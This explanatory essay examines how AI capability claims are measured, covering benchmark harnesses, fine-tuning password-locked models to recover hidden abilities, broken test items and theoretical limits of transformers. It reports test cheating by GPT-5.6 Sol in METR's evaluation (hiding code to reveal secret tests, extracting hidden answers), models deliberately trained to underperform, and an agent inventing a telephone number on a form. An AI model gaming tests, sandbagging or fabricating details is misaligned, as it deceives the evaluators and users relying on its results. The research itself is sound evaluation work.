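The dispute over which of these scores measures the model began in July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The score puzzled OpenAI because Sol had beaten the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI's staff examined Sol's attempts, and *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes that went with them, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages, and Sol began to lose track of what it had done.

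OpenAI then ran the games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as many output tokens. Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the same scale.

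ARC Prize's tests of Astra, published on September 3, deserve more trust than OpenAI's test. OpenAI had an interest in a better score and ran its own test on public games, whereas ARC Prize ran both harnesses itself on games that it does not publish. Its Standard harness lets a model select which visible notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that OpenAI designed for its models, which compact long conversations and preserve the reasoning between requests in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. Among the combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49 per cent fewer tokens, and the adapter was also more than three times as fast.

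With reasoning effort set to none, the score still rose from 35.2 to 96.7 per cent. If the model produced no private reasoning at that setting, there was none to preserve, so most of that gain must have come from how the adapter handles the conversation history. Testing each feature separately would show whether it did.

ARC Prize defends the Standard score as a measure of the model. It thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games through a minimal interface, deciding for itself what to write down, and it wants to compare all companies' models under the same conditions. The Decoder reported that it gave OpenAI the same answer in July. An older worry was that people who build a harness may put their own intelligence into it. In tests with Duke University, according to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1 per cent in a game known beforehand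 and 0 per cent in an unfamiliar one.

OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures the settings along with the model. It trains and sells its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes the reasoning tests them under conditions they were not built for. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* replies that an assembled system scored 99.9 per cent, whereas OpenAI sells a model. TNW grants that any developer can use the same features through OpenAI's programming interface. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls the adapter proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers. Both accounts can be true if TNW means customers, who can switch the features on for an OpenAI model, and Live Science means competitors, who cannot use them to run their own models.

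The Duke result is a good argument against harnesses that contain a strategy for a particular game. It is a weak argument against the Provider Adapter, which manages memory, contains no advice about any game, and helped on games that ARC Prize keeps private. Human players also remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The higher score therefore disproves the claim that GPT-6 Astra cannot master these games.

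Astra's 99.9 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent come from different harnesses, though many reports compare them directly, as TNW admits its own launch coverage did. Sol's figure comes from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent. The two models therefore differ by about 55 points on the same harness. The other 37 points of the 92-point gap between the published scores come from changing the harness and, to a small extent, the effort setting.

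It is still easy to make the same mistake, because the summary table in ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78 per cent and GPT-6 at 99.95 per cent in a single column, although the first figure matches the score with the Standard harness and the second the score with the Provider Adapter. By November the column also showed 99.09 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. The harness affects other companies' models as well as OpenAI's. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, previously at 30.2 per cent, cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built.

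### Tools

Both ARC-AGI-3 harnesses leave the model to play without outside help. ARC Prize lets models run code or search the web only when it has declared the tool for a particular test. It made an exception with a third harness, PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run its own programs. Astra built a set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards and patrols, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added one for combat, one to model the patrols' movements and one to check its predictions against what it saw. ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

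A tool may also remove an obstacle that has little to do with intelligence. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, describes a Robocurve experiment in which OpenAI's Astra had to stand three bottles upright using physical robot arms. With the original controls, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then gave it new control tools, developed with OpenAI's programming agent Codex, that let it adjust the speed of movements and send several commands without waiting for a model response between them. With these tools, Astra succeeded in all 10 attempts, in a median of 4 minutes, and the average computing cost fell from $164.34 to $12.72. Robocurve allowed the same number of calls to the model in both conditions.

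Ten attempts is a small sample, but if the controls had made no difference, all five failures would have occurred with the old controls only about 1.6 per cent of the time. The second ten attempts suggest that the failures were mostly not due to poor spatial judgement or clumsy planning, though a tester who had seen only the first ten might reasonably have blamed either.

### Human help with incidental obstacles

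Some obstacles remain whatever tools a model has, because they exist to stop automated programs. Websites use puzzles called CAPTCHAs to keep such programs out, and online services limit how many requests a program may send. An agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps) that stops at one of these obstacles will normally fail a benchmark task, however skilled it is at the rest of the work. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting people step in at such points. In an open-world evaluation, as the paper defines it, researchers give an agent one or a few long tasks, usually in the real world. They help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, record each intervention, and study the logs closely instead of relying on a score.

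In their first experiment, an agent had to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. They were more interested in the paperwork than the programming: certificates, screenshots, a privacy policy, compliance forms and a review by Apple. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 in an agent harness called OpenClaw and gave it a virtual Mac and the necessary accounts. Preparing this took about eight hours of human work. In about 45 minutes, the agent built a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in the forms and submitted everything. Apple approved the app ten days later.

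People had to intervene five times. Four of these interventions were due to a crash in OpenClaw or to Apple's rules, such as the one that stops software from clicking through its two-factor login. Kapoor and colleagues count only the fifth as a limitation of the agent, which could not find login details they had given it earlier. It asked for help, then found a stored key and continued without logging in again. They describe this as a failure to keep track of things over a long run, not an inability to log in. They concede that blaming the crash on the infrastructure was a judgment call.

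The whole run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and the agent spent the rest checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through the wait, without being asked, it handed these checks to subagents and began keeping shorter memory files, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. A benchmark budget of $100 would have covered all the work that tested the agent's ability, but not the wait for Apple's decision.

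The logs also show that the agent made up a telephone number when Apple's form asked for one. The researchers had told it they would judge it on how much avoidable help it needed, and they suspect that this encouraged it to invent the number instead of asking. If they are right, one sentence in the instructions changed how a 2026 frontier model filled in a form that the sentence did not mention. Apple's approval does not prove that the app is well made, because its sound switch does nothing and its store page shows a badly formatted screenshot.

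This experiment shows that the agent could publish an app with a little help, but it is much weaker evidence of how often an agent would succeed. One success in one attempt is consistent, by the usual statistical standard, with a true success rate as low as 5 per cent. Researchers would need many runs under identical conditions, without special help, to estimate the average success rate. A hundred runs at $1,000 each would cost $100,000. In a comparable project at Anthropic, Claude agents wrote a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run), and a single run cost about $20,000.

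Best-case and average performance therefore need different tests. Kapoor and colleagues want to give early warning of what may soon become common, so one well-funded success is enough for them. A company deciding whether to let an agent handle its app submissions needs the average, including the runs that stall over a lost password. The researchers recommend reporting success per dollar, or pass@k for a large k, alongside a best case when the budget allows.

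### Fine-tuning a model with a hidden ability

All these methods leave the model's weights unchanged. Developers who test for dangerous abilities can also fine-tune the model on the task. Measuring how well this works requires models whose hidden abilities are already known, and natural examples are rare. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a certain password, and otherwise to imitate the answers of a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

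The main experiments hid four abilities: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining why code is wrong, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. For code, a model with seven billion weights learned to imitate the poor answers of a model with one billion, so anyone who prompted it normally would have taken it for a weak programmer.

On tasks that call for a long answer, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 were not much better than four. MMLU required a few hundred, perhaps because a model learns less from a one-letter answer than from a page of worked code. Demonstrations from one area also unlocked performance in others, in some cases even when each area had its own password. Training on a subject that had never been locked did not help much.

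Poor demonstrations, taken from a weaker model called Llama-7B, worked less well. The locked models surpassed Llama-7B but often stayed far below what they could do with the password, however many demonstrations they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, which fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. In the code-explanation task, even correct demonstrations left a gap, but examples of the model's own best explanations closed it. The style of the demonstrations seems to have been harder to imitate than their content.

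Often nobody can demonstrate a skill but somebody can recognise success. Testers can then use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In one version, the locked model produced 640 answers in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64 from each round. That made 32,000 answers in total, whereas a handful of demonstrations had been enough before. The method recovered most of the ability to write code and explain errors. It did much worse on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a weak model so bad at the subject that correct solutions were rare. Reinforcement learning failed altogether when the researchers had trained a model to produce random text without the password, because there were no successful attempts to reward.

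In the mathematics case, the researchers knew the model had the ability because the password brought it out. An evaluator who didn't know about the password and tried only reinforcement learning might have reported that the model could not do much mathematics even after training. This weakness matters most for abilities that exceed those of human demonstrators. Reinforcement learning is the obvious method for those, but it depends on the model sometimes succeeding on its own.

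Real hidden abilities may be harder to unlock than password-locked ones. The password gave the models a simple rule for when to perform, whereas a natural failure may depend on the context in more complicated ways. The locks were also added by fine-tuning, which tends to make shallow changes that further fine-tuning easily reverses. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues built very small models that had the lock from the beginning of their training. Unlocking them took two to four times as much data, which was still a small amount. The experiments do not cover a developer who deliberately makes a model resistant to fine-tuning, or a model that underperforms to serve its own goals.

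### When does elicitation become teaching?

With enough training, a model can learn almost anything that its designers can score, so "it could do this after further training" is a weak claim unless someone limits the training. Prompts raise the same problem. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and that a prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the capability itself. A model that translates French words when asked to act as a professional translator already knew them, but a model given a French–English dictionary in the prompt may only be looking them up.

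For fine-tuning, a tester can ask whether the training data contained enough information to teach the skill. One solved programming exercise cannot teach a model to program, so a model that writes good code after training on it must already have had the ability. Similarly, a few hundred multiple-choice answers cannot supply the facts needed for thousands of other questions. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this by training the locked models on the weak model's bad answers, and performance rose slightly on two of the four tasks. An improvement after training therefore does not show that the data taught the model anything.

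Reinforcement learning is harder to classify, because the training signal consists only of scores for the model's own attempts and includes no solutions. Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether this training gives models new abilities or only makes existing ones more likely to appear. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics.

Yue and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcement learning mainly brings out abilities the base model (the version before this training) already has. According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, they found that trained models beat base models when each gets a few attempts per problem, but fall behind when each gets many. To see how this can happen, suppose a base model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each of two problems, and training changes these chances to 90 per cent and 0.1 per cent. With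 one attempt, the average score rises from 10 to 45 per cent. With 100 attempts, the base model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model scores only about 55 per cent. Yue and colleagues' findings suggest that training made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, but less able to solve some others. There is also a theoretical reason to expect this, since a model that never produces a correct solution to a problem never earns a reward for one. The locked mathematics models failed to recover for much the same reason.

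Others, including Yuan and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues (both 2025), reply that training can produce new combinations of skills. In artificial tasks designed to separate basic skills from the ability to combine them, they found that pass@k rose substantially after training, which should not happen if training only makes solutions the model could already produce more likely.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* takes their side and offers an explanation that needs nothing more than multiplication. Suppose a problem has M steps, and the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of solving the whole problem is then

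P = p^M

With five steps and p = 0.3, this comes to 0.24 per cent. If training on single steps raises p to 0.7, each step becomes a little more than twice as reliable, but the chance of solving the whole problem rises about seventyfold, to 16.8 per cent. The paper sets its threshold for inability at about 2.3 per cent and its threshold for reliable success at about 12.5 per cent, so the model moves from inability to reliable success without any training on the five-step problem.

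To test this, the researchers invented exercises in four algebraic systems, one of them based on the moves of a Rubik's cube, so that models could not have memorised the answers. They trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families only on single operations, with 3,200 examples for each system, and then tested them on 800 expressions requiring two to five operations. After training, the models could solve some expressions they had not solved before. Their success rates on the longer expressions correlated with the product of their success rates on the separate steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

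The experiment is good evidence that practising the parts of a task can enable a model to do the whole task. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on where one sets the threshold. A model with a 0.24 per cent chance of success on each attempt would fail 128 times in a row about 73 per cent of the time, and a tester might well conclude that it could not solve the problem. With 2,000 attempts, it would have a more than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Someone who believes the ability was latent can reasonably argue that the model could already solve the problem and that the tester stopped too soon.

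That reply gets weaker as the chain grows longer. If the model gets each of 20 steps right with probability p = 0.3, its chance of success is about one in 29 billion, too low for any user to overcome by retrying. If training raises p to 0.95, the model solves the problem more than a third of the time. If the tiny chance before training counted as a latent ability, then a monkey at a typewriter would have the latent ability to write a sonnet. For long tasks, a model gains the ability when its individual steps become more reliable.

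The two camps also disagree less than they appear to, because their results can both be true of the same method. Yue and colleagues compared models on whole problems that the base model sometimes solved, so training could only change how often it succeeded. The algebra experiment trained a model on steps it could already do, then tested it on whole problems it couldn't solve before. Neither result comes from a model of GPT-5.6's size, and developers publish too little about how they train such models for outsiders to know how much of their skill came from reinforcement learning. The Baidu model's first successes on the 2026 AIME problems came only after further training. That fits either account, since the model might have solved some of them before that training if given a few thousand attempts.

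An inability claim has to account for further training only if the people it covers could train the model. OpenAI's customers cannot fine-tune GPT-5.6 Sol, so a claim about what they can do with it need not include further training. OpenAI can train the model, and so could anyone who stole the weights. Whoever makes a claim that covers them has to state how much training it allows for, in examples, attempts or money.

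Further training can also take abilities away. The training procedure in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* maximises the average reward over all problems, and it sometimes made a model worse at particular problems, including single steps that the model had handled before. The paper calls this capability erosion. If an updated model fails a test that its predecessor passed, both results may therefore be correct.

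## How often does the fault lie in the test and not in the model?

A model can also fail because the test is wrong. The answer key may contain a mistake, the instructions may omit a requirement that the marking program checks, or the task may have no solution. Such faults cause a growing share of recorded failures as models improve.

Suppose 10 per cent of a benchmark's items are broken, so that even a correct answer fails, and a model scores 88 per cent. Broken items account for 10 of the 12 missing points, so only 2 must be the model's own errors. A weaker model that scores 50 per cent loses the same 10 points to broken items and 40 to its own errors. Broken items cause b / (1 − s) of the failures, where b is the share of broken items and s is the score. That is 20 per cent for the weaker model and 83 per cent for the stronger one. Broken items also hide progress, since a rise from 86 to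 88 per cent looks small but halves the model's own errors.

### Audits of coding and mathematics benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of programming ability. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real problem report in an open-source project. The model gets the report and the code and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the 138 tasks.

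The most common fault, in 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, was a test that required a particular way of writing the fix. In one task, the hidden tests loaded a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the problem report, so a working fix that used another name failed. In a further 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things the report did not mention. One report described a single bug in a mathematics library, but the original programmers had fixed three bugs at once and the tests covered all three.

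The 59.4 per cent applies only to tasks that were hard for o3, which are likely to include most of the broken ones. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4 per cent of the whole benchmark. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6 per cent, and the best score was already within three points of that.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, where the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Programming agents reviewed these tasks, with a researcher making the final judgment, and confirmed that 200 were broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. Engineers working separately, five to a task, confirmed 249, or 34.1 per cent.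 OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is broken, which may be too low because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through.

OpenAI has an interest in blaming the tests, because it sells models that these benchmarks rate. But some of the faults it found had made models look better than they were. If the broken 30 per cent of tasks were impossible to pass, no model could score above 70 per cent. A model that scored 80.3 per cent must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these have tests that accept an incomplete fix. This was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks.

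FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI that typically take a specialist several hours each, had even more errors. In May 2026, a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a human review would follow. The corrected version came out on June 12. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42 per cent of the original 350. Epoch was revising the entire benchmark, so this percentage covers all the problems and not only those that models failed.

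In FrontierMath's easier tiers, 1 to 3, 128 of the 300 problems had errors. If every error had made the recorded answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 57 per cent. Some errors may have left the recorded answer intact, so the real ceiling was probably higher. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50 per cent on the old version, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the correction, while the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same. The faulty version was therefore more reliable for comparing models than for identifying what they could not solve.

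### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many readers took as proof that reasoning models cannot really reason. They gave models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini four kinds of puzzle in increasingly large versions. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero on every puzzle. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to use fewer reasoning tokens, although they had more available. They did no better on the Tower of Hanoi when the prompt included the method for solving it.

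Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed the model Claude Opus as his co-author. He later said that the paper had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but two of its objections were serious. Apple had required the models to write out every move in the Tower of Hanoi, and the number of moves roughly doubles with each added disc. Apple had also counted failures on unsolvable versions of a river-crossing puzzle like any other failures. In that puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river by boat, and no one may be left with another person's partner unless their own is there too. This is impossible for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. Lawsen also reported that models did well on a tower of 15 discs when he asked them to write a program that prints the moves instead of listing the moves themselves.

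The objection about length explains failures only on the largest towers. A tower of n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves. At about ten tokens a move, 13 discs would need some 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 that Apple allowed. But the models already failed at around ten discs, which need only about 10,000. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiments in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) and still saw failures at around eight discs, even when they let the model give its moves a few at a time. The models did solve river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. These puzzles are easier than their size suggests, because that many pairs can cross only in a boat that holds at least four, and with such a boat repeating one pattern is enough. Apple also reported failures with three pairs, which do have a solution, so the objection about unsolvable puzzles does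 not explain those failures.

The failures on the Tower of Hanoi were therefore partly real, but a sudden collapse does not show that a model has reached the limit of its reasoning. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time. By the formula P = p^M from the previous section, it would complete 8 discs in 78 per cent of attempts, 10 discs in 36 per cent and 12 discs in 2 per cent. The curve falls steeply even though the model is equally good at every single move. (This does not explain why the models began to think less.)

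Later in 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson and colleagues) showed how much rare errors matter. Their system asked a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for one move at a time and took repeated votes on each move. It completed all 1,048,575 moves of a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi without a mistake. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 mini two months before Apple's paper appeared, so the improvement did not depend on a newer model.

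Newer models would still fail Apple's test at some size. GPT-5.6 Sol's output limit of 128,000 tokens is enough to write out the solution for about 13 discs in the format Apple used. With 15 discs, Sol would fail however well it reasoned, unless it could write and run a program.

### A ceiling that depends on the measuring scale

The way researchers measure capability can also create an apparent limit. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) looked for concepts that language models cannot convey to each other in words, however capable they become. The study used 1,270 criteria for judging texts such as jokes, news pages and peer reviews. One criterion is whether a joke ends with a surprise. Fourteen open models with 1.2 to 73 billion weights applied each criterion to 300 texts. For each criterion, the researchers plotted each model's agreement with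 the consensus of the other models against an index of its general capability.

A criterion counted as "bounded" if agreement levelled off below what the strongest models reached on simple rules a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. Agreement was still rising with capability on 884 criteria and levelled off at or above that reference on 321, while 65 were bounded. Many of the 65 concern identity and social groups, such as a comic persona or a community's in-jokes.

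The count of 65 bounded criteria depends heavily on the capability index, which Spangher and colleagues based on 240 questions with checkable answers. When they combined the sub-scores from those questions differently, the models stayed in almost the same order but the count fell to 12. When they spaced the models evenly by rank, it rose to 273. The original index spread the four strongest models over 0.42 units, while the recombined index put them within 0.13 of each other. If four strong models agree with the consensus equally well and are far apart on the horizontal axis, they form a long flat stretch and the curve seems to have reached a ceiling. If they are close together, the flat stretch almost disappears and the same results can look like a curve that is still rising.

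The list of bounded criteria is even less certain than the count. Fitting the curves to only the odd-numbered texts gave 41 bounded criteria, and fitting them to only the even-numbered texts gave 92. Only 15 of the original 65 were bounded in both fits.

Spangher and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6, which is far more capable than the 14 models behind the curves. It stayed below the reference on all 65 bounded criteria, but also on 64 of 65 comparison criteria that had not been bounded, so the first result is not strong evidence of a limit. On the simple rules, where a program can determine the right answer, GPT-5.6 was more accurate than the strongest of the 14 models (0.93 against 0.86, where 0.5 is chance) but agreed less with the consensus. A model that applies a rule more exactly than the others do therefore loses marks under this measure.

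Some of the apparent limits in humour came from the texts. The researchers used short jokes from the website Reddit, and a one-line joke cannot show a persona that an author keeps up over many pieces. In a further experiment, one model labelled texts by a criterion and a second model tried to work out the rule from the labels. When longer humour pieces from the magazine McSweeney's replaced the jokes, the second model recovered more of the rule for 15 of the 17 bounded criteria that could be compared, while a comparison group did not improve on average. Parody and absurdism were among the criteria that improved most, while others, such as whether a joke is likely to spread online, stayed about the same. Some concepts may still be out of reach for models of this kind, but the study does not yet show how many or which.

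### How to count cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

Sometimes the verdict depends on a scoring rule. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In its June report, METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if it counted attempts in which the model cheated as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, while 11.3 hours is about the same as the time horizon of the older Claude Opus 4.6.

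METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It thinks prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

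METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure. This suits a customer, who doesn't get the program they asked for if the model only fools the tests. But a failure recorded this way is weaker evidence of inability, because a model that takes a shortcut may never have tried to do the task properly. Counting cheating as success overstates ability, because reading the answer takes a different skill from working it out. Discarding the cheating attempts, which seems fairest, left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks and a 95 per cent interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Even 11.3 hours is not a safe minimum, because any cheating that METR missed counted as success.

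METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that Sol could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions because of that review, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

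### Leaked answers

A model can also pass without cheating during the test if its training data contained the answers. Researchers call this contamination, and it makes a model look more capable than it is. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about the tasks over 15 turns, varying its approach. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the problem report and the original fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment from code that another fix had changed. GPT-5.2 recalled a fix almost exactly.

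GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting with a particular name, although the problem report did not make that requirement clear. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. Suppose that a model fails 95 of the 500 tasks, a score of 81 per cent. If it failed all 82 faulty tasks, only 13 of its failures would be on sound tasks. If it passed 31 of the faulty tasks from memory, 44 would be. The score is the same in both cases, but in the second the model has failed more than three times as many sound tasks.

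Answers can also leak during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past code changes.

Testers can look for leaks by keeping some answers secret. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems and solutions, so Epoch AI compared GPT-5.4 Pro's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its results on the rest. In Tiers 1 to 3 the model solved 52 per cent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 per cent of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In Tier 4, the hardest part, it solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 per cent of those it could not, the opposite of what a leak would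 produce. Tier 4 allows a cleaner comparison because in Tiers 1 to 3 OpenAI had the text of every problem and lacked only some of the solutions, but Tier 4 has only 20 unseen problems.

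## Is there anything a language model cannot do in principle?

A better prompt, more computation or a corrected test can overturn most claims that a language model cannot do something. A few claims rest instead on an argument about how the model works, and if that argument is sound, no test result will refute them. The argument may apply only to the bare model, to the model with its tools and memory, or to every possible computer. People often quote an argument about the bare model as if it settled what AI systems can do.

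### What goes in and what comes out

The simplest limits concern a model's inputs and outputs, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's lack of audio output. OpenAI lists Sol's knowledge cut-off as February 16, 2026, so its training data contain no news from after that date. Sol might guess the winner of a match played the following week, but no prompt can retrieve the result from its weights. Its context window, which holds both input and output, is 1,050,000 tokens, so Sol cannot read an archive ten times that size in one go.

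These limits are certain, but they apply only to the model without tools, and OpenAI supplies tools that get around most of them. Sol can look up recent news with web search, go through a large archive piece by piece with file search, and operate other programs with a computer-use tool. A developer can pass Sol's text to a speech program. Some tools only partly overcome a limit. For example, file search gives Sol the passages that seem relevant, which may not be enough for a question that depends on comparing every document with every other.

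### How much a model can work out in one pass

A less obvious limit comes from the architecture. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are neural networks made of a stack of layers. Each layer updates the numbers at every position in the text at the same time, using information from earlier positions. After the last layer, the model produces one token. A longer text requires more computation in each layer but adds no layers, so the number of sequential steps used to produce each token is the same whether the text has ten tokens or ten thousand.

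Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this observation into a theorem by comparing transformers with circuits made of threshold gates. A threshold gate takes any number of bits and checks whether at least (or at most) k of them are 1. The class TC0 contains the problems these circuits can solve when the longest path from input to output stays fixed as the input grows, and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that such circuits can simulate any transformer whose internal numbers use a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length, so a single pass can solve only problems in TC0. *Transformers in Uniform TC^0* (2024) extends the result to numbers far more precise than anyone could use in practice, so the limit does not come from rounding.

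TC0 includes adding and multiplying long numbers and sorting lists, because these tasks split into parts that can be done at the same time. Following a chain of changes seems to be harder. For example, suppose a ball is under one of five cups in a row, and each of 1,000 instructions rearranges the cups. Finding the ball at the end means composing all 1,000 rearrangements, which mathematicians call permutations.

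Following the ball through the list takes 1,000 steps. A team of helpers could do it faster by merging neighbouring instructions, since one rearrangement followed by another is itself a rearrangement. The first round leaves 500 instructions, the second leaves 250, and after ten rounds there is only one. Each time the list doubles in length, the team needs one more round. A transformer with a fixed number of layers must therefore run out of rounds at some length, unless there is a shortcut that handles lists of any length in a fixed number of rounds. Most complexity theorists believe that no such shortcut exists for five cups, but nobody has proved it. (For four cups there is one.)

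The theorem is therefore conditional, and, as Merrill and Sabharwal stress, it also applies only to inputs that are long enough, which Sol's may not be. If each instruction takes at least one token, Sol's input has room for fewer than a million instructions, and 20 rounds of merging would be enough. OpenAI has not published Sol's number of layers, but GPT-3 had 96. If each round takes no more than four layers, a network that deep could, with the right weights, solve every cup puzzle that fits into Sol's input, though training may never produce those weights. If Sol loses track of the ball after 50 instructions when it has to answer at once, the cause is probably what it has learned and has little to do with TC0.

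Merrill and Sabharwal list other problems that a transformer cannot solve in a single pass if similar conjectures hold, including solving systems of linear equations and checking whether a sentence fits a grammar supplied with it. They also suggest, more speculatively, that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. Developers rely on that parallelism to train on trillions of tokens, so they cannot easily give it up.

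### What written steps add and what they cost

The proof does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output, as every chatbot does, and Merrill and Sabharwal pointed this out at the time. As in the Web of Lies task, a model that writes down each intermediate result, here the position of the ball, only has to work out one easy step at a time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves more generally that a transformer that writes T intermediate steps can do about T steps of sequential work, however few layers it has. In its experiments on composing permutations and other serial tasks, transformers that had to answer at once needed very many layers or failed altogether, and writing out the steps made up for having few layers.

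*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how what a transformer can compute depends on how much it writes before answering. The table applies these results to an input of 1,000 tokens. It ignores constant factors and includes only the cost of output, at OpenAI's listed price for Sol of $20 per million tokens.

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What the transformer gains | Steps for n = 1,000 | Cost |
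|---|---|---|---|
| about log n | Little; no known example of a reasoning problem where it helps | 10 | under $0.01 |
| about n | Following the cups, and any other process with a fixed number of states | 1,000 | $0.02 |
| about n² | Finding out whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets | 1 million | $20 |
| about n³ | More of the class P, the problems solvable in a number of steps that is a fixed power of n | 1 billion | $20,000 |

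If the number of steps can be any fixed power of the input length n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, including the linear equations that a single pass cannot solve. The proofs assume a slightly modified transformer and error-free steps. In practice, models sometimes make errors, and even rare errors make a long chain of steps likely to fail, as in the Tower of Hanoi.

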